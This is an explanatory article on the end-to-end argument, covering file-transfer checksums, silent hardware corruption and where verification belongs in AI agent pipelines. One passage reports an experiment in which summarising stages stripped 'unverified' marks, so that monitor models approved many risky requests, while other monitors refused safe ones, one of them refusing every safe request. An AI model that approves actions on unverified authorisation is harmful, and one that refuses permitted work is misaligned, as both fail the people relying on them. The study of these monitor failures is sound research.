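# The end-to-end argument: where verification belongs in a chain of steps

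## What the end-to-end argument says

The end-to-end argument is a principle of computer system design. It helps a designer decide which part of a system should perform a function that several parts could perform, such as making sure that a file arrives intact. Its central claim is that some functions need knowledge that only the two ends of the system have. The parts in between can do some of the work, which may save time, but the ends still have to do the job themselves. Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave the principle its standard form in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984).

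The reasoning is older than the paper. In *10% packet loss stops TCP flow*, a message to a mailing list on network design, Reed (2005) dated the first draft to late 1978 or early 1979. Reed had been working on TCP, one of the protocols that carry Internet traffic, and finishing a doctoral thesis under Saltzer at MIT. Saltzer noticed that Reed kept arguing, in different disputes, for putting functions at the edges of the network instead of inside it. Most designers moved whatever they could into the shared operating system or the shared network. Reed added that the three authors invented none of the individual cases, but saw that many existing arguments had the same form and described it. *End-to-End arguments in system design*, a short working draft by Saltzer (1980), already contains the thesis and the main example. The three authors presented a version at a conference in Paris in April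 1981, and the journal version followed in November 1984.

The end-to-end argument addresses an everyday problem for designers. After drawing a boundary around the communication system, they must decide where to put functions that could sit on either side of it. The communication system could perform them, the programs that use it could, the two could share the work, or each could do its own version. Designers often have to specify a network before anyone knows which programs will run over it, so they are tempted to add functions that might help. The end-to-end argument gives them a reason to resist adding these functions.

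### Careful file transfer

The paper's main example is a program that has to move a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damage. The work takes five steps:

1. At A, the file transfer program calls on the file system to read the file from disk, in blocks of a fixed size.
2. The program passes the file to A's communication software, which splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets from A to B.
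4. At B, communication software takes the data out of the packets and hands them to the half of the file transfer program that runs there.
5. That half calls on B's file system to write the data to B's disk.

A careful designer would worry about five threats, and they do not line up neatly with the steps:

1. The disk at A returns wrong data, although the file was sound when the computer stored it.
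2. A mistake in the software (the file system, the transfer program or the communication system) garbles the data during buffering or copying, at either computer.
3. The processor or its memory has a passing error during the same copying.
4. The network loses a packet, changes bits in it, or delivers it twice.
5. One of the computers crashes partway through, after doing an unknown amount of the work.

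One way to cope is to reinforce every step. The designer can keep duplicate copies, set timeouts with retries, add redundant data that expose errors, and write recovery routines for crashes, until each threat is improbable enough. Saltzer and colleagues see two problems with this. First, ruling out software mistakes requires correct programs, which are hard to write, and whoever writes the file transfer program does not write all the other software that handles the file. Second, if each failure is already fairly rare, brute-force protection such as doing everything three times looks wasteful.

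Their alternative is "end-to-end check and retry". It relies on a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents so that almost any change to the file changes the number. Computer A keeps a checksum with the original. The five steps run as before, with no special protection. Then the half of the program at B reads the new copy back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A, where the program compares it with the original checksum. If they agree, the program declares the transfer committed. If they differ, something went wrong somewhere, and the program can start again from the beginning.

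B reads the copy from the disk and not from memory, so the comparison also covers the last write. A stored its checksum before the transfer began, so the comparison also detects a bad read at A. If B crashes, A receives no matching checksum and never commits. The procedure works without predicting what might go wrong, since a programming mistake and a burst of noise on the line both produce a mismatch. However, a mismatch doesn't show where the damage happened, and trying again doesn't fix a lasting fault. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" would therefore take two or more failures on the same file as a sign that some part of the system needs repair.

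Suppose the network's builders guarantee reliable delivery, using a checksum on every packet, sequence numbers and internal retries. This handles damage to packets in the network, but not damage from a bad disk, a copying mistake, a memory error or a crash, so the file transfer program still needs its own checksum for the whole file. Once the program has that checksum, the network's extra work affects how often the program must start over, and so how efficient the transfer is, but not whether the file it finally accepts is right.

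An end point is the place where the purpose of the whole process is known and a person or program uses its result. In the file transfer example, the end points are the two halves of the file transfer program. A final check, such as the comparison of file checksums, tests the finished result against what the user originally asked for. An intermediate check, such as a packet checksum, tests one step or handoff before the result is finished.

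Even this final check can miss an error. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors objects to the word "completely" in the statement of the end-to-end argument. Two programs can keep a message completely secret from everything between them by encrypting it with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. They can't be completely sure that a file arrived intact, because a damaged file can happen to have the same checksum as the original. Saltzer and his co-authors ask only for a checksum that makes this chance negligible. Their "completely" is best read as meaning that the final check covers every step of the path, with a small chance of error at each.

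### A faulty gateway at MIT

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network system at MIT where everyone left out the final check. The system joined several local networks through gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next. Each packet had a checksum on every hop between gateways, because the designers assumed that the main danger was the corruption of bits during transmission. Application programmers knew about this checksum and concluded that the network was reliable, not realising that nothing protected the data inside a gateway.

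Then one gateway developed a temporary fault. As it copied data from its input buffer to its output buffer, it swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. A checksum calculated for the next hop, after the swap, would have matched the damaged packet. Programmers were repeatedly sending the source files of an operating system through this gateway. A file of 50,000 bytes would usually survive a single passage, but after twenty passages it would have suffered one swap on average. Some of the files were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings and correct them, which Saltzer and colleagues call the ultimate end-to-end error check.

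The packet checksums had all worked as designed. A checksum on each whole file would have exposed the damage on the first bad transfer, but the programmers had not added one because they believed another part of the system was already detecting such damage.

The engineers of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, had a similar problem a decade earlier. McQuillan (1973), in *Software checksumming in the IMP and network reliability*, recalls that they first assumed only the communication lines were error-prone. The machines that forwarded packets, called IMPs, had hardware checksums for the lines but none for their own memories. In 1971 a faulty memory in the IMP at Harvard produced routing messages full of zeroes. Neighbouring IMPs then treated Harvard as the fastest route to every destination, which disrupted traffic across the whole network. Early in 1973 engineers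 traced further errors to a region of memory in Utah and to interfaces that dropped or added bits, with each interface fault causing two or three detected errors a day.

Their remedy, installed that June, was a software checksum that the first IMP calculated when a packet arrived from the sending computer and the last IMP verified just before delivery, so the packet was protected all the way between them. It used an eighth of an IMP's processing capacity for full-length packets. Engineers who agree that a check should run from end to end can still disagree about where the ends are. McQuillan calls this an end-to-end checksum, but its ends were the first and last IMPs, which left out the users' computers. A checksum that reached those computers was still only planned.

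### Three readings of the argument

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" concerns functions that can be implemented "completely and correctly" only with knowledge that the application at the end points has. The communication system cannot provide such a function by itself, though an incomplete version there may sometimes be useful "as a performance enhancement".

People have drawn very different lessons from the paper. Mittal, in course slides at the University of Illinois, calls it the sacred text of the Internet, with "endless disputes about what it means" and support for everybody's position. The disputes about checking come down to three claims: that the end points must check, that only performance can justify an intermediate check, and that intermediate checks are useless.

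The end points of a file transfer must check the file because the network, however good, cannot detect faults that arise outside it. According to Mittal, the argument is more about which layer is responsible for a function than about which machine runs it. This is a helpful correction, because a check can run on the right computer but in too low a layer. In the standard example, given by Moors, TCP cannot detect an error in writing the file to disk because it has finished its work before the file gets there. Many people still regard TCP as the end point of the transfer because it runs on the receiving computer.

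The "must" applies only to programs that need a correct result. In a textbook chapter, *The Network as a System and as a System Component*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) concede that many applications rely on the checksum in the transport protocol (the layer to which TCP belongs) and never add their own. Moors thinks this is often sensible, because reading a file back from disk doubles the disk traffic at the destination and errors inside a single computer are rare enough for most purposes. On this account, the justification for omitting the check is trust in the machine, not the end-to-end argument.

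Saltzer and colleagues give their longest defense to the claim that only performance can justify an intermediate check. Saltzer and Kaashoek explain it with the checksum on a single link. If the link catches a damaged frame, it can resend just that frame. Without the link's checksum, the error stays hidden until the final check, and the program may have to repeat the entire transfer. The checksum is worth having if it saves more work than it adds, but the designer can leave it out and the file will still arrive intact. All of this assumes that a final check exists and catches the errors in question. Without one, people rely on the intermediate checks for a guarantee they weren't designed to give, as happened at MIT.

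"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" rejects the claim that intermediate checks are useless, and describes the idea of leaving reliability entirely to the end points as "too simplistic". The claim is an easy misreading of the paper's summary, which describes low-level functions as possibly redundant or of little value *when compared with* their cost. A reader who forgets the comparison will take this as a blanket dismissal. The 1980 draft did not contain the warning against oversimplifying or the story of the gateway. Moors observes that the paper's success led many people to accept its principle as dogma.

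"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls the argument "not an absolute rule, but rather a guideline", a sentence that a course at UT Austin (2025) still gives its students, because where verification belongs depends on the application and on a careful choice of end points. For example, the same speech leads to different designs when two people are talking live and when one leaves a recording for the other. Saltzer and Kaashoek likewise treat it as one argument for a designer to weigh against others.

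### Tape reels, bank audits and receipts

The paper's oldest example is about tape storage rather than networks. In the 1950s, systems analysts who kept files on large numbers of magnetic tape reels repeatedly tried to build a "reliable tape subsystem". Every attempt failed because of flaky drives, careless operators and system crashes. Eventually it became normal for each application to have its own checks and recovery plan, on the assumption that error detection lower down would at best make those checks fail less often. The backup system of Multics, an operating system that MIT helped develop, still worked this way years later. It labeled its records and kept several copies of every file, even though the tape format beneath it already had powerful error correction.

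Policy and law require banks to audit their accounts. The audits find errors of coordination deep in the database and errors of substance, such as a withdrawal from the wrong account, which can occur even when the database stores exactly what the clerk entered. Since the audits will catch the coordination errors anyway, Saltzer and colleagues suggest, a bank may do better with a cheap method that makes them very rare than with a costly one that eliminates them. They find the same reasoning in telephone exchanges, whose designers do not protect individual calls against loss because the caller will probably dial again.

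Delivery receipts show most clearly the difference between what the network can confirm and what the end point can. The ARPANET returned a small packet to the sender for every message it delivered. This helped control congestion but was of little use to applications. A program that asks another computer to do something needs confirmation that it was done. Much can go wrong after the request arrives, and only the application at the far end can confirm that it was completed. Duplicate requests raise the same problem. A network can discard its own accidental copies of a message, but if a user gets no response and logs in a second time, the network can't distinguish the repeat from a new request. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also extends the argument to encryption.

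### Final and intermediate checks in an agent pipeline

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task with some independence. It reads material, uses software tools and decides what to do next. In an agent pipeline, several agents each do one stage of a task and pass their output on. Suppose a firm wants to know why customers complained last year. An orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the task among the other agents and collects their work, has one agent gather the complaints. A second sorts them by cause, a third counts them, and a fourth writes the report. A handoff occurs whenever work or information passes from one stage to the next.

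An intermediate check in this pipeline might confirm that the sorting agent assigned a cause to every complaint, or that the counts add up to the number of complaints. A final check tests whether the finished report correctly answers the firm's question for the year the firm meant. The end point is the manager who asked the question and will act on the answer, or a program that has the manager's full request. Coming last does not make the agent that writes the report an end point. If it received only a table and an instruction to write two pages, then, like TCP in the file transfer, it is on the right machine but lacks the information the check requires.

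*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes an experiment with a real pipeline in which one language model summarised a note, another compressed the summary for storage in memory, and a separate monitor read the result and approved or refused a request. Each note contained a claim that the request was authorised, marked as unverified. With the mark in place, the monitors approved almost none of the 40 risky requests, but they also refused many of the 16 safe ones, and one of the three monitor models refused them all. After the notes had been summarised and compressed, the monitors refused no safe requests, but their approval rate for risky ones rose to between 0.57 and 0.81. The first two stages had often dropped the mark and left only a statement that the authorisation existed.

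The lost mark may not explain the whole rise, because the handoffs also changed how long the notes were and how assertive they sounded. When the experimenters used a larger summariser that usually kept the wording about verification, approval of risky requests stayed high; the caveat tended to come at the end, after the claim it was meant to qualify. These were small models, and the rates need not carry over to stronger ones. But the layout of the pipeline is instructive whatever the models. Although the monitor came last, it lacked the information for a final check because it judged each request by what the earlier stages had left of the note.

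Another choice is who carries out the check. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, Meiklejohn (2026) distinguishes agents that check their own work, which is fast but leaves them blind to their own mistakes, from designs with a separate verifier. A person could also do the check, but the volume of work makes that harder. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, told Fortune (2026) that there can be so much finished work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Stewart said programming teams are already having agents imitate checking procedures from safety-critical industries, so that no human has to verify ten thousand lines of code.

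Intermediate checks can make a long chain of agents much more reliable. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) calculates the chain's chance of success as the product of the stages' success rates, assuming that the stages fail independently. A check that catches a share *v* of the errors at a stage with success rate *r* raises that rate to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*). A chain of ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time. Adding a check at every stage that catches 80% of the errors there raises each stage's success rate to 99% and the chain's to about 90%. Without the assumption of independence, the chain's chance of failure is still at most the sum of the stages' chances of failure, here 10%. The formula assumes that every caught error is repaired. It also assumes that if every stage succeeds, the user gets what they wanted. For that reason,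 the paper calls the result a planning tool and, citing the end-to-end argument, leaves correctness of meaning to the end points.

Some designers of agent systems think the end-to-end argument undervalues intermediate checks by treating them as an optimisation. *VReAct* (2026) argues that verification is instead part of the structure of an agent system, as testing is in software engineering. In a long task with many dependent parts, one unchecked intermediate result can contaminate everything after it. However, the paper claims a practical benefit only for one family of short tasks and models of one tier. Contamination alone also does not show that intermediate checks are more than an optimisation, because if a final check catches the contaminated result, the user loses only time and money. The objection has force where the final check would accept the contaminated result, or where the damage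 is done before that check.

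## Why a check at every step is not a check of the whole

How much we can rely on a check depends on its span, which is the set of steps whose errors it can detect, and its miss rate, which is the share of faulty results it accepts. A packet checksum has a tiny miss rate but spans only one link. A manager who skims a finished report covers every step that produced it but may miss many errors.

In these terms, the case for a final check goes as follows:

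1. Some errors arise outside the span of every intermediate check.
2. A final check spans all the steps.
3. The process therefore needs a final check, however good the intermediate checks are.
4. Once the final check is in place, the intermediate checks change only the cost.

The claims get weaker further down the list. Measurements strongly support the claim about errors outside every span. The claim about overhead depends on a miss rate as low as a good checksum's, which many other checks don't achieve.

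### Errors that no intermediate check covers

*When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) compared two checks on Internet packets. On each link, the hardware at one end adds a checksum called a CRC (cyclic redundancy check), and the hardware at the other end verifies it. The sending computer also calculates a TCP checksum, which the receiving computer verifies. If only the links damaged data, the TCP checksum would catch almost no errors, because the CRCs should already catch all but 1 in 4 billion.

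Stone and Partridge studied Internet traffic recorded over two years. According to the abstract in the conference programme, 1 packet in 30,000 failed the TCP checksum, even on links with CRCs. They used software to look for recurring patterns of damage in 100,000 of the failed packets. It identified nearly 100 patterns or likely causes, which came from all levels of the network and explained about half of the errors. The rest were unexplained, so the study gives stronger evidence of how often errors escape the link checks than of where they begin.

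*What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?* (Stone, 2001) quotes Partridge, who described one cause from memory. Some systems had corrupted about 1 packet in 100 because a bad network adapter in the sending computer damaged the data after the TCP checksum was calculated but before the CRC was. The CRC therefore matched the damaged data, and the link accepted it. The faulty gateway at MIT had the same effect in the middle of a path. A CRC with a lower miss rate would not have helped in either case, because the damage occurred outside the span that the CRC checked.

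Processors are another source of such errors. The 1984 list of threats to a file included a temporary error in the processor, but operators of large data centres have since found processors that keep making the same mistake. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, calls the affected cores "mercurial" (a core is a unit of a processor that executes instructions). Most system software relies on the assumption that a broken core will stop working, but a mercurial core keeps running, and often the only symptom is a wrong result.

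Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) describe a case at Facebook in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. Before decompressing a stored file, the company's software calculated the file's size and went ahead only if the size was greater than zero. On one machine the calculation sometimes gave zero for a file that had contents, so the software never wrote that file to the output database. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. Several engineering teams eventually traced the problem to a single core, number 59, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 every time instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1<sup>52</sup>.

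The size test was itself an intermediate check, and because of the faulty core, it caused the loss. The damage was discovered because an application had kept its own list of the compressed files and could no longer recover some of them.

Other companies report similar faults, which are rare in any one chip but common across a data centre. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 corrupted data silently. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, put the figure at around 10 in 10,000. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices. The companies used different chips and tests, so a threefold gap is not surprising. Mitra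 and colleagues regard their counts as a lower bound because nobody knows how thorough the tests are.

Hardware protections do little against these faults. Error-correcting memory, for example, detects a stored bit that has changed, but it cannot recognise a wrong answer that the processor stored correctly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors that ByteDance had used to train language models. Memory error counts did not correlate with the wrong calculations, and temperatures, clock speeds and status registers looked the same as on healthy devices.

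Testing each device separately did not solve the problem either. In ByteDance's experience, standard industry stress tests miss more than 60% of defective devices, because many faults appear only with particular operations and input values. Tests before deployment exposed only a quarter of the faults, and 40% emerged around a year later. The sample is small, but it shows why a component that passed its test can still spoil a result later or on inputs the test did not cover.

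In an agent pipeline, the intermediate checks may test the wrong property. *Maat* (2026), which proposes a system for checking handoffs between agents, distinguishes data that have the right structure from data that obey business rules. An invoice can have every field correctly formatted and still include a discount that an earlier agent made up. If each handoff has only a format check, none of the checks will catch the invented discount.

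### Where the span of a final check begins

A final check that compares a result with a reference covers only what happens between the creation of the reference and the comparison. In the file transfer example, the check covers the whole transfer but not the original writing of the file. If the program that produced the file had made a mistake, A would have stored a checksum of the incorrect file, and B's copy would have matched it.

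Wang and colleagues found that checksums offer limited protection against faulty processors. If a processor produces a wrong result before the software calculates the checksum, the checksum will match the corrupted data. At Facebook, the application's list of files was useful because it didn't depend on the calculation that had gone wrong.

The hardware that runs a check can also fail. One processor at Alibaba Cloud had a defect in an instruction used to calculate checksums, and a storage application running on it kept reporting that users' data were corrupt. Engineers needed weeks to find the cause. In another incident, a faulty processor led a service to report 26 data errors in about four and a half hours, all of them false. These false alarms waste time and cause work to be repeated, but they do not let a damaged file through.

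Persistent faults also make checking and retrying less reliable, since core 59 would have given the same wrong answer on every attempt. Mitra and colleagues think this is rarely a serious problem on complex chips, because the chip's internal state differs between runs and the error often changes with it. Retrying on a different machine removes most of the risk of repeating the error.

### What remains when every step passes

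In one mathematical model, perfect checks at every step are enough, which seems to contradict the claim that a process needs a final check *however good* the intermediate checks are. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a task of *n* steps in which each attempt at a step goes wrong with probability *ε*. Each attempt takes one unit of work and is followed by a perfect check that takes *c* units, and the agent repeats the step until an attempt passes. The finished result is then always right, and the expected total work is *n*(1 + *c*)/(1 − *ε*). For ten steps with a 5% error rate, and checks that take as much work as the attempts, the total is about 21 units, compared with 10 for doing each step once without checks.

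A final check would add nothing in this model, because every possible error occurs within a step and is covered by that step's check. Real pipelines also have errors in the way the steps fit together. Take the firm that wants to know why customers complained last year. Suppose the gathering agent collects the complaints that arrived last year, and the counting agent counts them by the date the firm closed them. Both agents follow their instructions and pass their checks. The report leaves out every complaint that is still open, and only someone who compares it with the firm's question will notice.

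So "however good" has to mean however reliable the intermediate checks are within their spans. A designer who could show that those spans together cover every possible error, including mistakes in dividing up the task, would not need a final check. But this is hard to show because it requires a complete list of the possible errors, which a final check does not need.

Google's experience with defective chips shows how many defects can get past several layers of checks. For one widely used server type, Mitra and colleagues counted the defective machines that each method found. Each row leaves out the machines that an earlier method had caught.

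| Method | Defective machines found, per million | Share of all those found |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Tests on machines in service | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crash records and other warning signs | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks built into important services | 393 | 10% |

The checks in the last row are the closest to the end point, because they look at what the software produced and not at the health of the machine. They found almost 400 defective machines per million that had passed every other test. Some of these machines had chips that were sound at first and failed later, so the earlier tests had no defect to find in them.

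The table also shows why miss rates are hard to know. Google knows what testing before deployment missed only because something later found it. Nothing comes after the final row, so the machines that it missed are not in the table. Similarly, Alibaba Cloud's testing before production found 90% of the faulty processors that its tests ever found, but Wang and colleagues know of faults that their tests could not detect.

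Relying on the end point here has a practical drawback. In a file transfer the final check takes little computation, but Mitra and colleagues found that the cost of detection rises sharply towards the bottom of their table, because programmers have to write extensive checks into each service. They would prefer manufacturers to find the defective chips before shipping them. Running every calculation twice and comparing the results would be a more general check, but Wang and colleagues consider it too expensive except for a small number of critical applications. Many services therefore have no final check on their calculations. Their operators accept some risk of silent errors, which may be reasonable when an error does little harm.

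### When intermediate checks change only the cost

The claim that intermediate checks change only the cost is true if the final check almost never misses an error. Saltzer and colleagues state this assumption for checksums, but their bank example also depends on it. If the audits miss some coordination errors, the cheaper method of preventing those errors leaves more of them in the accounts than the more expensive method would.

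Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, and each adds an error 5% of the time. All ten succeed in 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 59.9% of runs, so 40.1% of the results are faulty. Now add a final check that misses 20% of the faulty results and never rejects a correct one. Out of 1,000 results, it accepts all 599 correct ones and 80 of the 401 faulty ones, so about 11.8% of the accepted results are faulty.

If intermediate checks are added that halve each stage's error rate to 2.5%, the share of faulty results before the final check falls to 22.4%. The final check now accepts 776 correct results and 45 faulty ones, so 5.4% of what it accepts is faulty. In general, if *q* is the share of results that are faulty before the final check and *m* is its miss rate, the faulty share of accepted results is *qm*/(1 − *q* + *qm*).

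| Miss rate of the final check | Faulty share of accepted results, final check only | Faulty share with intermediate checks added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no final check) | 40.1% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 25.1% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 4 billion | about 1 in 6 billion | about 1 in 14 billion |

The intermediate checks cut the faulty share by roughly half in every row. In the bottom row, where the final check is nearly perfect, both shares are practically zero, so the user notices only that the average number of runs needed for an accepted result falls from 1.67 to 1.29. In that case the intermediate checks are a pure optimisation, as the end-to-end argument claims. With a miss rate of 20%, they also prevent more than half of the faulty results that would otherwise reach the user. Repeating rejected runs does not have this effect, since each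 new run has the same chance of producing an error that the final check misses.

The example assumes, among other things, that the final check raises no false alarms. If it wrongly rejected 10% of correct results, the faulty share of accepted results would rise from 11.8% to 13.0%, and the pipeline would need more runs.

Another assumption is that the stages fail independently. *Maat* calls the formula of multiplying success rates useful only as intuition, because agents reuse the output of earlier agents and an early defect can grow. The 40.1% is still exact if 5% is the chance that a stage goes wrong *when everything before it was right*. If 5% is instead each stage's overall error rate, the share of faulty results could be anywhere from 5%, if all the stages fail on the same runs, to 50%, if no two fail on the same run. With a miss rate of 20%, between 1.0% and 16.7% of accepted results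 would then be faulty. Reusing earlier output may do more harm by raising the miss rate, because later agents build increasingly coherent work around the wrong value.

The calculation also assumes that the final check's miss rate stays at 20% after the intermediate checks have removed half of the errors. This assumption matters most for safety. Suppose that only some errors are visible to the final check, and that it rejects any result with at least one visible error. The 20% miss rate then corresponds to each stage adding a visible error 3.8% of the time and an invisible one 1.2% of the time. If the intermediate checks halve the error rate by removing only visible errors, the faulty share of accepted results barely changes, from 11.8% to 11.5%. If they halve it by removing the invisible errors first, the faulty share falls to zero.

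Intermediate checks make accepted results safer when they catch errors that the final check would miss. Otherwise they mainly reduce repeated runs, even when the final check is poor. A designer who wants more safety should choose intermediate checks that examine different things from the final one. Asking more agents the same question may not help, because workers who receive the same wrong evidence may all repeat the same error, as Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*.

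### Miss rates in practice

Some checksums are not as close to perfect as the bottom row of the table. Stone and Partridge estimated that the TCP checksum fails to detect an error in about 1 packet in 200 million. Since it rejected 1 in 30,000, by that estimate it missed one error for every 6,700 or so that it caught. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015) describes a case at Twitter, where a switch was corrupting packets and recalculating the CRC of each packet it passed on. The receiving computers dropped most of the damaged packets, but at least one got through and put corrupt data into a cache, a store of frequently used data. The errors continued after engineers replaced the switch, and stopped only when they cleared the cache. The first explanation was that a few damaged packets happened to have valid checksums. A later update added that a bug in the operating system also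 contributed.

Checks that rely on a general impression of the result can miss far more. When a company trains a language model, engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data and depends on every part of the calculation. Zheng and colleagues tested its sensitivity by changing 10% of the values in a training run, by 1% in one trial and 10% in another. At first the loss differed from that of an undisturbed run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. On defective processors, individual values went wrong well before the loss visibly changed. To find the faulty device, ByteDance's engineers repeat the calculation on healthy machines and compare the intermediate results bit by bit.

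Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, found a similar problem when they planted 346 false statements in the work of four AI agents that analysed company finances in sequence. When they checked only the end of the pipeline, 58.4% of the errors survived, compared with 16.2% when they used the same verification tools at the handoffs. The end check improved on no verification by only 2.3 percentage points, which implies that it missed about 96% of the errors that reached it. In the ten-stage example, a final check with that miss rate would lower the faulty share only from 40.1% to 39.1%.

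The position of the check affected how many errors it caught. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the fourth, by which time the other agents had turned the false statements into derived figures and then into prose. Newer models would probably detect more at every stage. Comparing checks at several handoffs with one check at the end does not isolate the effect of position, because several checks also have more chances to catch an error. For a pipeline with a final check this weak, leaving out the handoff checks to save money would have let more than three times as many errors reach the reader.

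## What checks along the way are good for

When the final check is nearly perfect, intermediate checks can still save a lot of work and help people find a fault that keeps coming back, but they can't make the accepted results much safer.

### The cost of starting again

Saltzer and colleagues imagine a network that loses one message in every hundred. A file transfer program could send the whole file, check it at the end and start over if anything is missing. This works for short files, but the expected transfer time grows exponentially with the file's length.

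Suppose a task has *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole task then succeeds with probability *q* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Let *E* be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The program always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *q* that attempt fails and it has to start over, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*. Solving this gives *E* = 1/*q* = 1/*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

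With *p* = 0.99, a file of 100 packets takes 2.7 attempts on average, and a file of 1,000 packets takes about 23,000. For the longer file, the program would send about 23 million packets. A network that detected each loss and resent only the missing packet would send about 1,010.

But checks take work too, so more of them is not always better. Suppose an agent has a task of 100 steps, each right with probability *p* = 0.99, and every check takes as much work as five steps. The agent checks its work after every *k* steps and redoes only that segment if the check fails. Each attempt at a segment takes as much work as *k* + 5 steps, and the segment needs 1/*p*<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average. It yields *k* useful steps, so the average work per useful step is (*k* + 5)/(*k* · *p*<sup>*k*</sup>).

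The whole task takes about 606 times as much work as a single step with a check after every step, 287 times with one check at the end, and 153 times with a check every 20 steps. The table also shows how much work the task takes when the steps are less or more reliable.

| Steps between checks | Cost if steps are 95% reliable | Cost at 99% | Cost at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | 606 | 601 |
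| 5 | 258 | 210 | 201 |
| 10 | 251 | 166 | 152 |
| 20 | 349 | 153 | 128 |
| 50 | 1,430 | 182 | 116 |
| 100 (end only) | 17,735 | 287 | 116 |

If a check takes as much work as five steps, an agent that checks every step spends five times as much work on checking as on the task. An agent that checks only at the end of a 100-step task may make an error on the second step and carry on for another 98. The spacing *k* that minimizes the expected work satisfies *k*(*k* + *c*) = *c*/(−ln *p*), where *c* is the work of one check, measured in steps, and *p* is the probability that a step is correct. With *c* = 5 and *p* = 0.99, *k* is 19.9. If a check takes only a tenth of the work of a step, the agent should check about every three steps. The reliability of each step matters even more. With the five-step check, a single check at the end takes practically the same total work as two checks when steps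 are 99.9% reliable, but about 70 times as much as checking every ten steps when they are 95% reliable.

These figures assume that checks accept every correct segment and reject every faulty one, that the agent can return to the last approved state, and that a check takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. If the work grew in proportion to the number of steps, spacing out the checks would save nothing, and checking every step would take the least work overall.

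A check on the last 20 steps doesn't cover the whole result. Adding a final check that does, and that takes as much work as each of the others, raises the total work from 153 to 158. If the intermediate checks miss 20% of the faulty segments, and a perfect final check sends the agent back to the beginning whenever it finds an error, the total rises to about 188. That is still far below 287, and the agent never delivers a faulty result. This is why Saltzer and his co-authors say that the lower levels of a system don't need to be perfectly reliable. They suggest building in whatever reliability takes little effort, then checking whether the remaining errors cause an acceptable number of retries.

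The end-to-end argument doesn't determine which part of the system should make these early checks. The file transfer program could do it, if the receiving computer periodically sent back a checksum of the portion it had received so far. That keeps the network simple, but every application has to supply its own early checks. If the network makes the checks, it can repair a loss sooner, on the hop where it happened, but applications that don't need the service also bear the overhead. Saltzer and colleagues think a designer needs to know a great deal about the particular system to choose well.

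### A million steps without an error

In some tasks, intermediate checks save so much work that no one could finish without them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Suppose a model gets 1 move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the rate the researchers measured for responses of normal length. If its work were checked only at the end and it started again after each failure, the expected number of attempts would have 456 digits.

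Their system called the model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move. The model received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the question until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because such responses were more often wrong. The run took more than three million calls and produced no errors.

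If the right answer receives each vote with probability *p* and has only one wrong competitor, it wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>). With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a required margin of two gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a margin of three gives 99.9%. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only a little faster than the number of steps. If each call had to produce a sequence of *m* moves, the number of calls would grow exponentially with *m*, because every move in the sequence would have to be right at once. Resending whole files leads to exponential growth for the same reason.

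The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the models never had to work out how to approach the task. Each call contained everything the model needed for its move. The votes covered the new position as well as the move, so they also checked the information passed from one call to the next. The strategy allows only one right move from each position, which let an ordinary program count identical answers. Errors were rare and mostly unrelated. When the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

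Voting compares a model's answer with other answers from the same model, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how much this matters in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces swap places along a line. Most moves were easy for the models, but they got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the right answer receives 40% of the votes, it wins 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required, and less than 2% of the time when a lead of ten is required. With voting on every step, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 pieces a side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

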